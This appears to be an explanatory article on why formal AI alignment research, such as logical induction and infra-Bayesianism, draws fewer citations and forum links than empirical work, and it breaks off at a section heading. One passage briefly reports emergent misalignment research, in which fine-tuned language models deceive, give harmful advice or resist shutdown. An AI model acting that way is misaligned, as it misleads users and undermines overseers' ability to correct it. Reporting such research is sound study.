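# Why highly formal AI alignment research often receives little engagement, and how that shapes the field

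## What formal alignment research is and where it is published

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Formal alignment research is the part that mainly produces mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs about how an AI system, or an idealised agent standing in for one, would reason and act. Most alignment researchers instead train models, test them and report the results. Their papers generally draw more citations, comments and follow-up work than formal papers do. Researchers and funders disagree about why, and about whether it is a problem.

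*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind alignment research to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. There is less agreement about what would count as success. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, reserved the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that scientists still mostly cannot tell what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so current research uses a weaker definition, that of ensuring that AI behaves as intended. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), researchers often disagree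 even about what they are trying to align. A theorem about how an ideal agent should form beliefs clearly has a place under Soares and Fallenstein's definition, but someone who only wants a chatbot to behave as intended may reasonably wonder what the theorem is for.

### Theorems, arguments and experiments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can check it. They can check some work with experiments, some with formal methods, and "conceptual" work only by thinking about it.

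His own essay is a typical example of conceptual research. It argues that AI systems able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts would be easier to build safely than a superintelligence and would greatly help in building one. It then works through the ways the plan could fail. The essay contains no proofs or experiments, so a reader who doubts a step has to come up with a counterargument.

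The annual survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers emergent misalignment, an example of empirical research. Researchers train a language model further on one narrow antisocial task, and the model then deceives, gives harmful advice or resists shutdown in situations that the training didn't cover. Anyone with a similar model can repeat the experiment.

In formal research, people check claims by proving them. The example here is logical induction, a 2016 result that the next few paragraphs explain. But a proof shows only that the theorem follows from the definitions. People still have to think through the conceptual question of whether the definitions capture anything worth capturing.

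Plenty of research mixes these kinds of work. Researchers on "heuristic explanations", another entry in the survey, try to define mathematically what it means to explain a neural network's behaviour, and then use such explanations to predict which unfamiliar inputs will trigger extreme behaviour in a real network. Researchers on assistance games write down a formal model of an assistant that is unsure what its user wants, and also build environments for training one. Formality is therefore a matter of degree. A forum post with one definition and a toy example is only slightly formal. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism (a later theory of learning and decision by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel) are highly formal, because their results cannot be separated from the mathematics.

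### Logical induction

Probability theory works well for uncertainty about how a coin landed, but poorly for uncertainty about a calculation that hasn't been finished. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2 implies φ" is also true, because logicians count an implication as true whenever its conclusion is. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So if φ is true, a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before anyone has computed the digit. No real reasoner, human or artificial, is in that position. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets out to describe good beliefs about unproved mathematics for a reasoner with limited time to think.

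"Logical Induction" models a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner sets a price for the share, Pₙ(φ), between 0 and 1, which is its probability for φ. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually produces proved statements. Traders are programs that read the day's prices and place orders to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On any day, the possible values of a trader's holdings are those given by assignments of true and false that fit what the prover has established so far. A trader exploits the market if the highest possible value of its holdings grows without limit while the lowest never drops below some fixed floor. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.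 The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover.

That condition implies a great deal, because some trader could profit from any pattern the prices miss. If the price of φ swung up and down by a good margin forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high for unlimited profit, so the price must converge. If no efficient method can guess the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must settle near ten cents. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version without the proofs, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and the other ten follow.

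The algorithm is useless as software, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes resources and has no way to select what to reason about, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. They also concede that it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution in this area, which is why they began with a list of desirable properties. The appendices, which are nearly all proofs, run from page 79 to at least page 127.

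### From MIRI to language models

All five authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that produced most formal alignment research in the mid-2010s. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for some years mainly wrote and organised events about the risks of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, most of it in agent foundations, the search for a mathematical account of how agents reason, make decisions, and model a world that contains them.

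Soares and Fallenstein argued for working this way. They said testing cannot justify confidence in a system cleverer than its testers, because such a system will meet situations, and find solutions, that no test anticipated. They cited an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, meant to make an oscillator, turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. In addition to tests, they wanted an exact statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve, and their model was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, quite intelligently, that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. The tree is far too big to search to the end, but without the idea of that search there would be little reason to trust any practical shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for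 general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess, and their list of topics included reasoning under logical uncertainty. Work on that topic led to logical induction two years later.

The balance then shifted toward applied work, as machine learning kept succeeding and language models gave researchers something to experiment on. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) recalls that MIRI was "pretty much the whole field" when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. By 2021, according to Shimi, applied work had far more researchers, publications and prestige than conceptual work, which in Shimi's usage includes both MIRI's mathematics and arguments in prose. Applied work had the advantage of fitting within machine learning and drawing on skills that universities already teach.

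Counts of what people wrote give a less lopsided picture. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used a program to group alignment articles by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. The largest of the five groups, with 988 articles, was "alignment foundations", which they also identify as the field's historical origin. So foundational writing had by no means stopped by 2022. However, their collection favoured such writing, with about three times as many forum posts as preprints, and a forum post can be a page of notes. A few people also wrote a great deal of it. Stuart Armstrong's name is on 154 of the articles, Scott Garrabrant's on 95 and Abram Demski's on 94.

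Three years later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 10 outputs for agent foundations, 17 for emergent misalignment and 44 for sparse coding. Emergent misalignment was then a new topic, and sparse coding is a single technique for reading the internal activity of models. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, so the counts are rough, but agent foundations fairly clearly had the fewest outputs of the three. MIRI added a machine-learning agenda in May 2016 and later moved away from its formal programme.

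### The forum and the preprint server

Alignment researchers publish through two main channels. One is the Alignment Forum, which opened on 29 October 2018. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) explains that the LessWrong team built it, and that it replaced MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and took over all of its posts. The archive therefore included formal research from the first day. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, where anyone can join the discussion. Posting directly to the Alignment Forum is harder. Its Q&A page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the membership at about 50 to 100 people, who can post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. It also defends the choice of a forum over a journal on the grounds that publication is immediate and readers' votes serve as a kind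 of peer review.

A post's karma is the sum of those votes, which carry different weights. According to the voting guide by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth one or two points, while a "strong" vote is worth between one point, for a newcomer, and sixteen, for a user with 500,000 karma. LessWrong shows two scores for each Forum post, one from all voters and one from Forum members alone. The site asks people to vote up what they want to see more of, so high karma means that well-established users want more posts of that sort, even if none of them has checked a proof.

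Besides karma, a post collects comments and pingbacks. A pingback is a link from a later post, the forum's nearest equivalent of a citation. A LessWrong developer pulled pingback counts from the site's database, hoping to find "hidden gems" that voters had missed. Two prose essays top the resulting list, *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*. "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" is first, with 870 karma and 158 pingbacks, and "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" is second, with 334 karma and 73 pingbacks.

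The other channel is academic. Researchers post preprints on arXiv, a server that doesn't require peer review, and submit papers to machine-learning conferences, where reviewers accept or reject them. Services such as Google Scholar count citations to these papers, but there are no votes and usually no public discussion attached to the paper. Kirchner and colleagues found that the two channels divide the field roughly by method, with theoretical work mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. This is partly because conferences are a poor fit for the theory. adamShimi quotes another researcher, Ryan Carey, who urged people to publish at conferences but admitted that something like logical induction is very hard to get into them. On the forum, the difficulty is getting expert review after publication. The editors planning a new peer-reviewed journal for the field write in *An Alignment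 Journal* that work published only online often gets no deep expert review unless it is among the most popular.

### What counts as engagement

Engagement means observable use of a work by other people: citations, substantive comments, reviews, corrections, extensions and applications. These differ a good deal in how much effort they take and what they show.

Citation counts include both follow-ups, meaning later work by other people that uses or extends a result, and mere mentions. For example, *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, only mentions a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and others for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, dismissing it in half a sentence because no computable process can approximate it. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that fact in another 2013 paper, which is a follow-up because they had to work through the proposal to find the proof. Both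 papers add one to the proposal's citation count. Carey's remark that logical induction is hard to publish is also a mention, since anyone could make it without reading the mathematics.

Comment counts need the same care, because they don't distinguish substantive discussion from thanks and small talk, or many participants from a few. adamShimi's post has ten comments from three people, and five are Shimi's own replies. The exchange is still a good one, in which Rob Bensinger of MIRI disputes Shimi's account of what MIRI was trying to do.

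Some attention to research leaves no public trace. Kirchner and colleagues note that alignment researchers also share ideas in talks, half-public notes and instant messages. When Open Philanthropy was deciding on its grant to MIRI, it found few people clearly qualified to judge the research. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. He and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the foundation, reviewed logical induction from an in-person presentation, before there was a paper to cite.

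## What citations, comments and follow-up work show

People who say that formal alignment research gets little engagement usually have a few examples in mind. There is less systematic evidence, because nobody seems to have sorted alignment research into formal and empirical work and compared how much engagement each received. The available sources are a 2022 map of the field, a count of links between forum posts, and several newer datasets built for other purposes. They point to a gap, but the most-linked forum posts are mostly prose essays, with experiments nearly as rare as theorems.

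### A map of the field in 2022

Kirchner and colleagues analyzed 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. They fed each one's title and abstract to a program that turns text into 768 numbers, giving similar numbers to articles on similar subjects. Forum posts often lack an abstract, so the researchers used the first few paragraphs instead. A standard clustering method then divided the articles into five groups. The researchers looked at each group's leading authors and recurring words, then gave it a name. They concede that the choice of five was partly subjective.

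A few people wrote a large part of the 988 articles in "alignment foundations". The names of the five most prolific authors appear 444 times, which would be 45% of the articles if they never wrote together. In "tool alignment", the group that includes work on language models, the top five names appear only 75 times in 593 articles, or 13%. These figures are rough because the five groups add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the two sources contain, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

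Kirchner and colleagues were blunter in the forum post accompanying the paper. They called foundations research "critically important" but "poorly integrated into more applied alignment research", and described it as insular and advanced by comparatively few people.

Their evidence for poor integration is the map, on which the foundations articles lie well away from the applied ones. But the map measures how similar the wording of two articles is, not whether one engages with the other. An engineer writing about robots can use a theorem without sounding like a logician. The researchers also warn that differences in format between forum posts and arXiv papers affect the map. Most foundations work was on the forum and most applied work was on arXiv, so some of the distance between them may just reflect format.

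Missing data also explained some of the gap on the map between foundations and work on trained agents. The collection had fewer arXiv papers after 2019, which Kirchner and colleagues suspected was a mistake, so they trained a classifier to find alignment papers they had overlooked. Adding the papers it found filled in part of the gap.

"Alignment foundations" is only a loose stand-in for formal research. It includes a great deal of prose, and it probably leaves out formal papers that use the vocabulary of machine learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for example, formally defines the alignment problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both score points according to what the human wants, but the robot starts out not knowing what that is. The best way to play involves the human teaching and the robot actively learning. Three of the paper's four authors, Pieter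 Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, are among the five most prolific names in the "agent alignment" group, where most of the work trains agents by reward, so the paper very likely belongs there too. The poor integration on the map therefore describes one community and its way of writing, chiefly MIRI's, and may not hold for everyone who proves theorems about alignment.

### Links between forum posts

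LessWrong's pingback counts are a closer measure of engagement, because each pingback is a link that somebody chose to put in a post. For posts from 2022, the counts also separate links by the post's own author from links by other people. "AGI Ruin" again has the most links, and "Simulators" is second. "Death With Dignity" is fifth, though it ranks second when links from high-karma posts count for more. "Simulators", a long prose essay by a writer called janus, argues that a language model is best understood as something that can simulate many different characters, rather than as an agent with goals of its own. It has 128 pingbacks, 123 of them from other people.

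A post on PreDCA appears far down the same list. PreDCA is a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, co-author of infra-Bayesianism, for an AI that would work out mathematically which agents existed before it did, identify its users among them, infer what they want and help them get it. Only 3 of the post's 12 pingbacks come from other people.

The other nine links come from Tamsin Leake's own posts, and Leake also wrote the post they link to, which explains Kosoy's idea. Leaving them out is right for judging whether Leake's post found readers, but not for judging whether Kosoy's proposal did, because that omits the person who was doing the most with it.

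Self-links are also common among people who write series, whatever the subject. Steven Byrnes published an introduction to the safety of brain-like AI in chapters, mostly in prose. The chapter on long-term prediction has 18 pingbacks, 2 of them from others. David Gross's "Notes on Resolve", part of a series on virtues, has 28, all from Gross.

On a generous reading, five of the 99 posts on the list are formal and seven report experiments or experimental methods. Nearly all the rest are prose. The table lists the five formal posts, three of the experimental ones and two essays.

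| Post from 2022 | Main content | Karma | Pingbacks | From other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Simulators" | Prose | 612 | 128 | 123 |
| "Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation" | Prose | 285 | 43 | 42 |
| "A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking" | Experiments | 367 | 49 | 42 |
| "Mysteries of mode collapse" | Experiments | 279 | 33 | 30 |
| "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders" | Experiments | 126 | 17 | 16 |
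| "Discovering Agents" | Formal | 71 | 14 | 14 |
| "Abstractions as Redundant Information" | Formal | 64 | 19 | 12 |
| "RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference" | Formal | 114 | 13 | 12 |
| "Defining boundaries as directed Markov blankets" | Formal | 86 | 13 | 12 |
| "PreDCA" | Summary of a formal proposal | 50 | 12 | 3 |

The five formal posts average about 11 links from other people, and the seven experimental ones about 22. But both groups are very small, and all twelve posts had enough links to make the list. The list stops at 11 pingbacks, so it leaves out posts with eight links as well as posts with none. One missing post is a set of exercises in infra-Bayesianism by Diffractor, the pseudonymous author of the introduction to that theory, whose name is on 44 of the foundations articles in the 2022 map. The dates also matter a little, since posts from January 2022 had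 nearly a year longer to collect links than posts from December.

John Wentworth's "Why Agent Foundations?" explains in prose why anyone should do this kind of research. It has 42 links from other people, three times as many as the most-linked formal post. Wentworth's own formal post "Abstractions as Redundant Information" has 12. Forum users were quite willing to discuss the case for agent foundations, but they engaged much less with formal results.

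The formal posts that did best don't fit the usual complaint. All 14 links to "Discovering Agents" come from other people. The post presents a causal definition of an agent, roughly as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. "RL with KL penalties" concerns a common way to fine-tune language models, in which the model is rewarded for good answers and penalised for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The post shows that this amounts to updating the original model on evidence, as a Bayesian would. Both posts may have spread because they address things that machine-learning researchers already worked with.

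Early links are also a weak guide to later follow-up. The sparse-autoencoder post had 16 links from other people, hardly more than "Discovering Agents" had. But the 2025 survey of the field listed more than four times as many outputs for sparse coding, the technique the post describes, as for all of agent foundations.

Comments are harder to compare, because people comment on whatever they can follow. By late 2022, the introduction to the infra-Bayesianism sequence had 64 comments, while the post that sets out its basic mathematics had 16. The drop alone proves little, because introductions tend to draw more comments than later chapters.

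### Newer datasets

Work from 2025 and 2026 covers far more papers, but it mostly leaves formal research out or mixes it in with everything else. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) has a protocol for sampling at least 30 alignment papers from four sub-areas, none of which is formal theory: training on human feedback, safety evaluation, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, and robustness. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, but divides them only into safety and ethics. It finds that 83.1% of the links in its network stay within one side, and that a handful of people and papers hold the two sides together. Such insularity is evidently common in AI research, so formal researchers would be unusual only if they were much more cut off than this.

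The three largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts, and sorted those into 17 topics. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, had 657 papers, alignment training methods had 457, and agent foundations had 27, or about 1% of the safety papers.

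That is a very small number, and it fits Ryan Carey's remark that work like logical induction is hard to get into conferences. But two largely experimental topics also had few papers. AI control, which tests ways of using models safely even if they are trying to cause harm, had 9, and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them, had 5. Alignment researchers publish a lot of their work elsewhere, and the count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and forum posts. Because it covers only what conferences accepted, it is better evidence of where formal researchers can publish than of who reads them.

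Another way to find papers is to follow citations. Corm (2026), in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, started with about 350 papers from existing lists and suggestions by the language model Claude. Corm then collected some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and had Claude read the 3,000 or so that were clearly about AI safety. The database now holds nearly 4,000. The method suits experimental papers, which tend to cite the same well-known work, but it would miss a paper that cites two books on logic and five forum posts by Kosoy. Corm acknowledges that it under-represents blog posts and anything without an arXiv page, and that the choice of starting papers biases the result. A new researcher who looks for relevant work in such a database will find even fewer formal papers than exist.

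An older database had a similar difficulty. Riedel and Deibel (2020) collected citation counts for research on the safety of transformative AI, but put agent foundations and decision theory in a single "technical safety" category with all other technical work. They note that papers on the border of the field, closer to subjects such as self-driving cars or the interpretability of deep networks, have wider audiences and can dominate the rankings. Thousands of people with no interest in alignment can cite a paper about how networks represent images, but infra-Bayesianism has no neighbouring audience of that size.

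The low engagement with formal work doesn't reflect a general lack of interest in safety research. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that the average AI safety article has 33 citations, against 16 for the average article in AI as a whole. But citations are distributed very unequally, so these averages may not reflect how often a typical article is cited.

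### Three papers from 2016

Comparing papers from the same year removes one distortion, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. This is especially important because the field is growing so fast. The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, and ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026, so a paper published today is likely to have far more papers that could cite it in its first year than a paper from 2016 had.

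"Logical Induction" came out in 2016, the same year as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sets out five practical research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems, such as how to stop a system from causing side effects or gaming its reward. *Concrete Problems* has about 5,000 citations on Google Scholar, according to a commenter on *What holds AI safety together?*, a co-authorship analysis. That is as many as 150 average safety articles would have, if ETO's average is based on the same index. "Logical Induction" has far fewer citations than *Concrete Problems*.

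People sometimes compare these two papers, but the comparison is weak evidence that experiments do better than proofs, because "Concrete Problems" contains neither theorems nor new experiments. It is a research agenda that any machine-learning researcher can follow, and it gave thousands of later authors a convenient citation for explaining the purpose of their own work. Its success is evidence that readable agendas do well. MIRI's own agenda, which was also mostly prose, would be a fairer match for it than a 130-page paper on mathematical uncertainty.

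The last paper in the group, "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", is formal too, but both its original team and other researchers built on it. Researchers now call its model an assistance game, and by 2025 the survey of the field had a separate entry on assistance games, covering both theory and training environments.

Even matching papers by year can be difficult. Riedel and Deibel cite "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares. It was available by 2017 but wasn't published in a journal until 2020, so in their database it looks like a new paper with three years' worth of citations. "Logical Induction" can have a citation count that is too low, because it has a long version from 2016 and a short one from 2017. An author who needs only the idea can cite either, and Google Scholar doesn't always combine such pairs. In the discussion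 under *citability of lesswrong and the alignment forum*, one writer describes periodically merging entries by hand where the index had listed a single work as several.

### Correcting for the size of a subfield

A paper's citation count depends on how many people are writing papers that could cite it. Suppose, for illustration, that formal alignment researchers publish 20 papers a year and 30% of them cite a certain theorem. The theorem gets 6 citations a year. An experimental result cited by only 3% of papers in a subfield that publishes 2,000 a year gets 60. The experiment has ten times as many citations, even though the theorem is cited by ten times the share of papers in its subfield.

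The actual numbers of papers are uneven enough for this effect to be large. If all 27 conference papers on agent foundations cited the same theorem, that would give it 27 citations. An interpretability paper would get as many if about 4% of the 657 papers on interpretability cited it. Team size probably widens the difference, because each author may cite the paper again later. Kirchner and colleagues found that forum articles usually have one author or a small team, while a few arXiv papers have more than 60 authors.

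Raw counts exaggerate the gap, but dividing by the size of the subfield can overcorrect. A subfield may be small because most researchers considered it and chose to work on something else. If all but five people had abandoned formal work, and those five regularly cited one another, the corrected figures would show high engagement.

It also matters who the citations come from. If the invented theorem gets 2 citations from the 2,000 experimental papers, in addition to its 6 from formal papers, its citation rate is 30% among formal papers and 0.1% among experimental ones. For a theorem in pure mathematics, the first rate might be all that anyone cares about. But formal alignment research is supposed to eventually make AI systems safer, and most of the people who build and test those systems work outside the formal field, so the second rate matters more. Nobody has published either rate for real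 alignment papers. Calculating them would require deciding which papers count as formal, and including a paper such as "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" could by itself greatly raise the rate outside the formal field.

On the forum, the field's small size is a weaker explanation for low engagement. In the 2022 map, the foundations group was the largest of the five, with about 31% of the articles. Only five of the year's 99 most-linked posts were formal, and there would probably have been more if the group's writers had routinely built on one another's definitions and proofs. But much of the group's work is prose, and a handful of people wrote nearly half of it, so very few people may have been able to build on a given proof.

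### What the counts leave out

Citation indexes mostly miss forum posts. According to *citability of lesswrong and the alignment forum*, there is no easy support for citing them in academic papers. In *what are the requirements for being citable*, a forum author reports that Google Scholar had indexed at least one of their Alignment Forum posts, probably because of its formatting, but listed no citations for it. Authors who want to look respectable to conference reviewers also have a reason to cite a preprint instead of a post when both are available.

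This hurts formal research more than empirical research. An extension of an infra-Bayesian theorem will most likely be a forum post, which Google Scholar will probably not count, while an extension of a language model experiment will most likely be an arXiv paper, which it will count. Pingbacks, by contrast, miss every academic paper that cites a forum post. For example, "RL with KL penalties" was an academic paper as well as a post, and its 13 pingbacks don't measure how the paper fared. Adding the two counts wouldn't help much, because a link in a forum comment thread isn't equivalent to a citation in a conference paper.

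Citation counts don't measure the time people spend reading. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about a hundred hours on MIRI's agenda, which was a far more serious engagement than most citations but added nothing to any citation count. Similar effort no doubt goes on in reading groups and private messages about both kinds of research, though it is unclear whether formal work gets more of it or less. A theorem that takes a week to understand may generate a lot of private correspondence, or people may give up on the first day and never mention it.

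A citation does not always mean that somebody understood the work. Riedel and Deibel say that citations measure the amount of discussion at best, and compare their most-cited papers to the most discussed topics on Twitter. *What holds AI safety together?* considered and rejected citations as a measure, partly because it is hard to tell what a given citation means. It counted joint authorship of 200 papers instead, which shows who works together but not who used whose results. Corm had Claude go through thousands of safety papers and concluded that most were not substantive and that many authors were writing mainly to be cited by other academics. If that is even half true, some of empirical work's lead in citations comes from people who needed a reference more than the result.

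Formal papers also get citations that mention them without building on them. The only sure way to tell these from follow-up work is to read the citing papers, and for a theorem, that takes someone who can follow the proof.

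## How notation and prerequisites turn readers away

Following a proof in formal alignment research can take weeks of preparation. The best-documented case is infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing on the Alignment Forum in August 2020. Several people who tried to learn it wrote down where they got stuck. Even people who thought the theory was important had trouble learning it.

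### A world too large for any hypothesis

A standard Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses about its environment and adjusts those probabilities as evidence comes in. If one of the hypotheses is exactly right, which learning theorists call the realizable case, the agent's predictions eventually match what happens. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, point out that an AI acting in the real world is never in this case. The world contains the AI itself, and possibly more complex agents, so describing the world exactly would take more computation than the AI has.

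Kosoy made this point more sharply in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. A Bayesian agent can only work with hypotheses that take fairly little computation, so it is wrongly certain that the world takes little computation too. Without strong extra assumptions, ordinary probability theory guarantees nothing about how well such an agent will do.

Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose the environment is an endless string of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the bits, even the ones the agent can't predict, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can fix every second bit at 0 and leave the others open. Formally, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which every second bit is certain to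 be 0. For a single coin toss, a hypothesis might be the set of all probabilities of heads from 0.3 to 0.45.

The agent judges a plan by its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set, which gives a guaranteed minimum. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. The agent has many such sets and averages their worst cases, weighted by each set's prior probability, so it isn't pessimistic about everything. If the truth lies inside one of the sets, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

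So far, a reader needs little more than a first course in probability. As Kosoy told Filan, decision theorists and mathematical economists already used the main ingredient, sets of distributions, under the name "imprecise probability".

### A coin toss that ordinary updating gets wrong

The difficulty starts when the agent has to update its beliefs on new information. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a small game. The agent sees how a fair coin has landed, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It is in one of two environments and has no idea how likely each one is. In COPY, it gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

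The agent has four possible plans, with these expected payoffs:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of what the coin shows | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Always saying "tails" is the best plan under maximin, since it guarantees 0.5. (An agent that could randomise would do better. By saying "heads" on a quarter of the occasions when the coin landed heads, and "tails" the rest of the time, it would guarantee 0.625. The sequence allows only deterministic plans, partly because a random plan assumes a source of randomness that nothing else in the world can observe or disturb.)

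Suppose the coin lands heads. The obvious way to update is to condition each environment on heads. Heads was equally likely in both, so the agent learns nothing about which one it is in. Saying "heads" gets it 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gets it 0 and 1. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent is indifferent. But before the toss it had a clear preference, because a plan to say "heads" at this point would have lowered its guaranteed payoff from 0.5 to 0.25. An agent that updates like this may drop its best plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency.

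The mistake was to forget about the branch in which the coin landed tails. The agent had planned to say "tails" there, which was worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. These amounts still belong in the comparison, together with the payoff on heads, which also has a weight of 0.5:

- Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.25.
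- Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.5.

The agent now says "tails", as it had planned. To do this, it had to remember, for each environment, the probability of the branch it is in and the expected payoff from the branch that did not occur. An ordinary Bayesian can forget both. It has a single distribution, and adding the same constant to the value of every action doesn't change which action is best. When there are two environments with a different constant in each, the constants can change which environment is the worst case, and therefore which action is best.

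### From one idea to several new objects

The coin example is simple, but generalizing it takes a series of new definitions. The agent can't rescale its probabilities to add up to 1 separately in each environment, because that would lose the weight of the branch. A hypothesis therefore has to be a set of measures rather than a set of probability distributions. A measure is like a distribution, except that its total can differ from 1. Each measure is paired with a constant for the payoff from the branches that did not occur, and Kosoy and Appel call this pair an a-measure. After heads, COPY becomes a measure with total 0.5 and a constant of 0.5, while REVERSE HEADS becomes a measure with total 0.5 and a constant of 0.25. The constant depends on what the agent values and on what it would have done after tails, so an a-measure does not represent belief alone.

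The next object is the sa-measure, in which the measure may have negative parts if the constant is large enough to offset them. Diffractor and Vanessa admit that this looks odd, and compare it to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear during a calculation but not in its result. They also want any two distinct hypotheses to differ in a way that affects behaviour, so they need conditions that merge sets that lead to the same behaviour. A set that meets the conditions is an infradistribution, their replacement for a probability distribution.

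Sets of environments contain redundancies too. Suppose an agent chooses action 0 or 1 and considers two environments, one that always gives outcome 0 and one that always gives outcome 1. A third environment, where the outcome equals the action, could be added to the set. It behaves exactly like the first if the agent chooses 0 and exactly like the second if the agent chooses 1, so the agent can't tell under any plan whether the third environment is in the set. Belief functions therefore replace sets of environments. A belief function takes a plan and returns the set of sa-measures that could result from following it.

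Another device, the "Nirvana trick", deals with environments that predict the agent. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a nearly perfect predictor offers someone either one closed box or that box plus a second one containing $1,000. The predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses cannot directly include the claim that the predictor is right. Kosoy explained to Filan that the agent instead allows the predictor to guess anything, but assigns an infinite reward to any wrong guess. A wrong guess can then never be the worst case, so the agent, which plans for the worst case, acts as if the predictor will be right. It takes one box because its worst case is then a million dollars, compared with $1,000 if it takes both.

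The trick fails in some versions of the problem where the boxes are transparent, and the authors ended up distinguishing causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses. They also describe the whole theory a second way, in terms of expected values. Kosoy told Filan that a probability distribution is basically a way to turn payoffs into expected values. Ordinary expected values are linear, meaning that the value of an average of two gambles is the average of their values. Infra-Bayesian expected values are concave, meaning that the value of the average can be higher. Legendre-Fenchel duality, a branch of mathematics, links this description to the sets of measures. Kosoy thinks the second description is more elegant, but the sequence starts with the first, so readers need both.

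Each object has a purpose, but readers usually have to learn the object before they see much use for it. According to the introduction, the sequence "requires loading a tower of novel concepts" and nobody can read it in one sitting. The sequence's contents page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, lists 24 posts, 15 of which consist of proofs. Eight of those 15 cover the 58 propositions in one chapter, "Less Basic Inframeasure Theory".

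### Readers who bounced off

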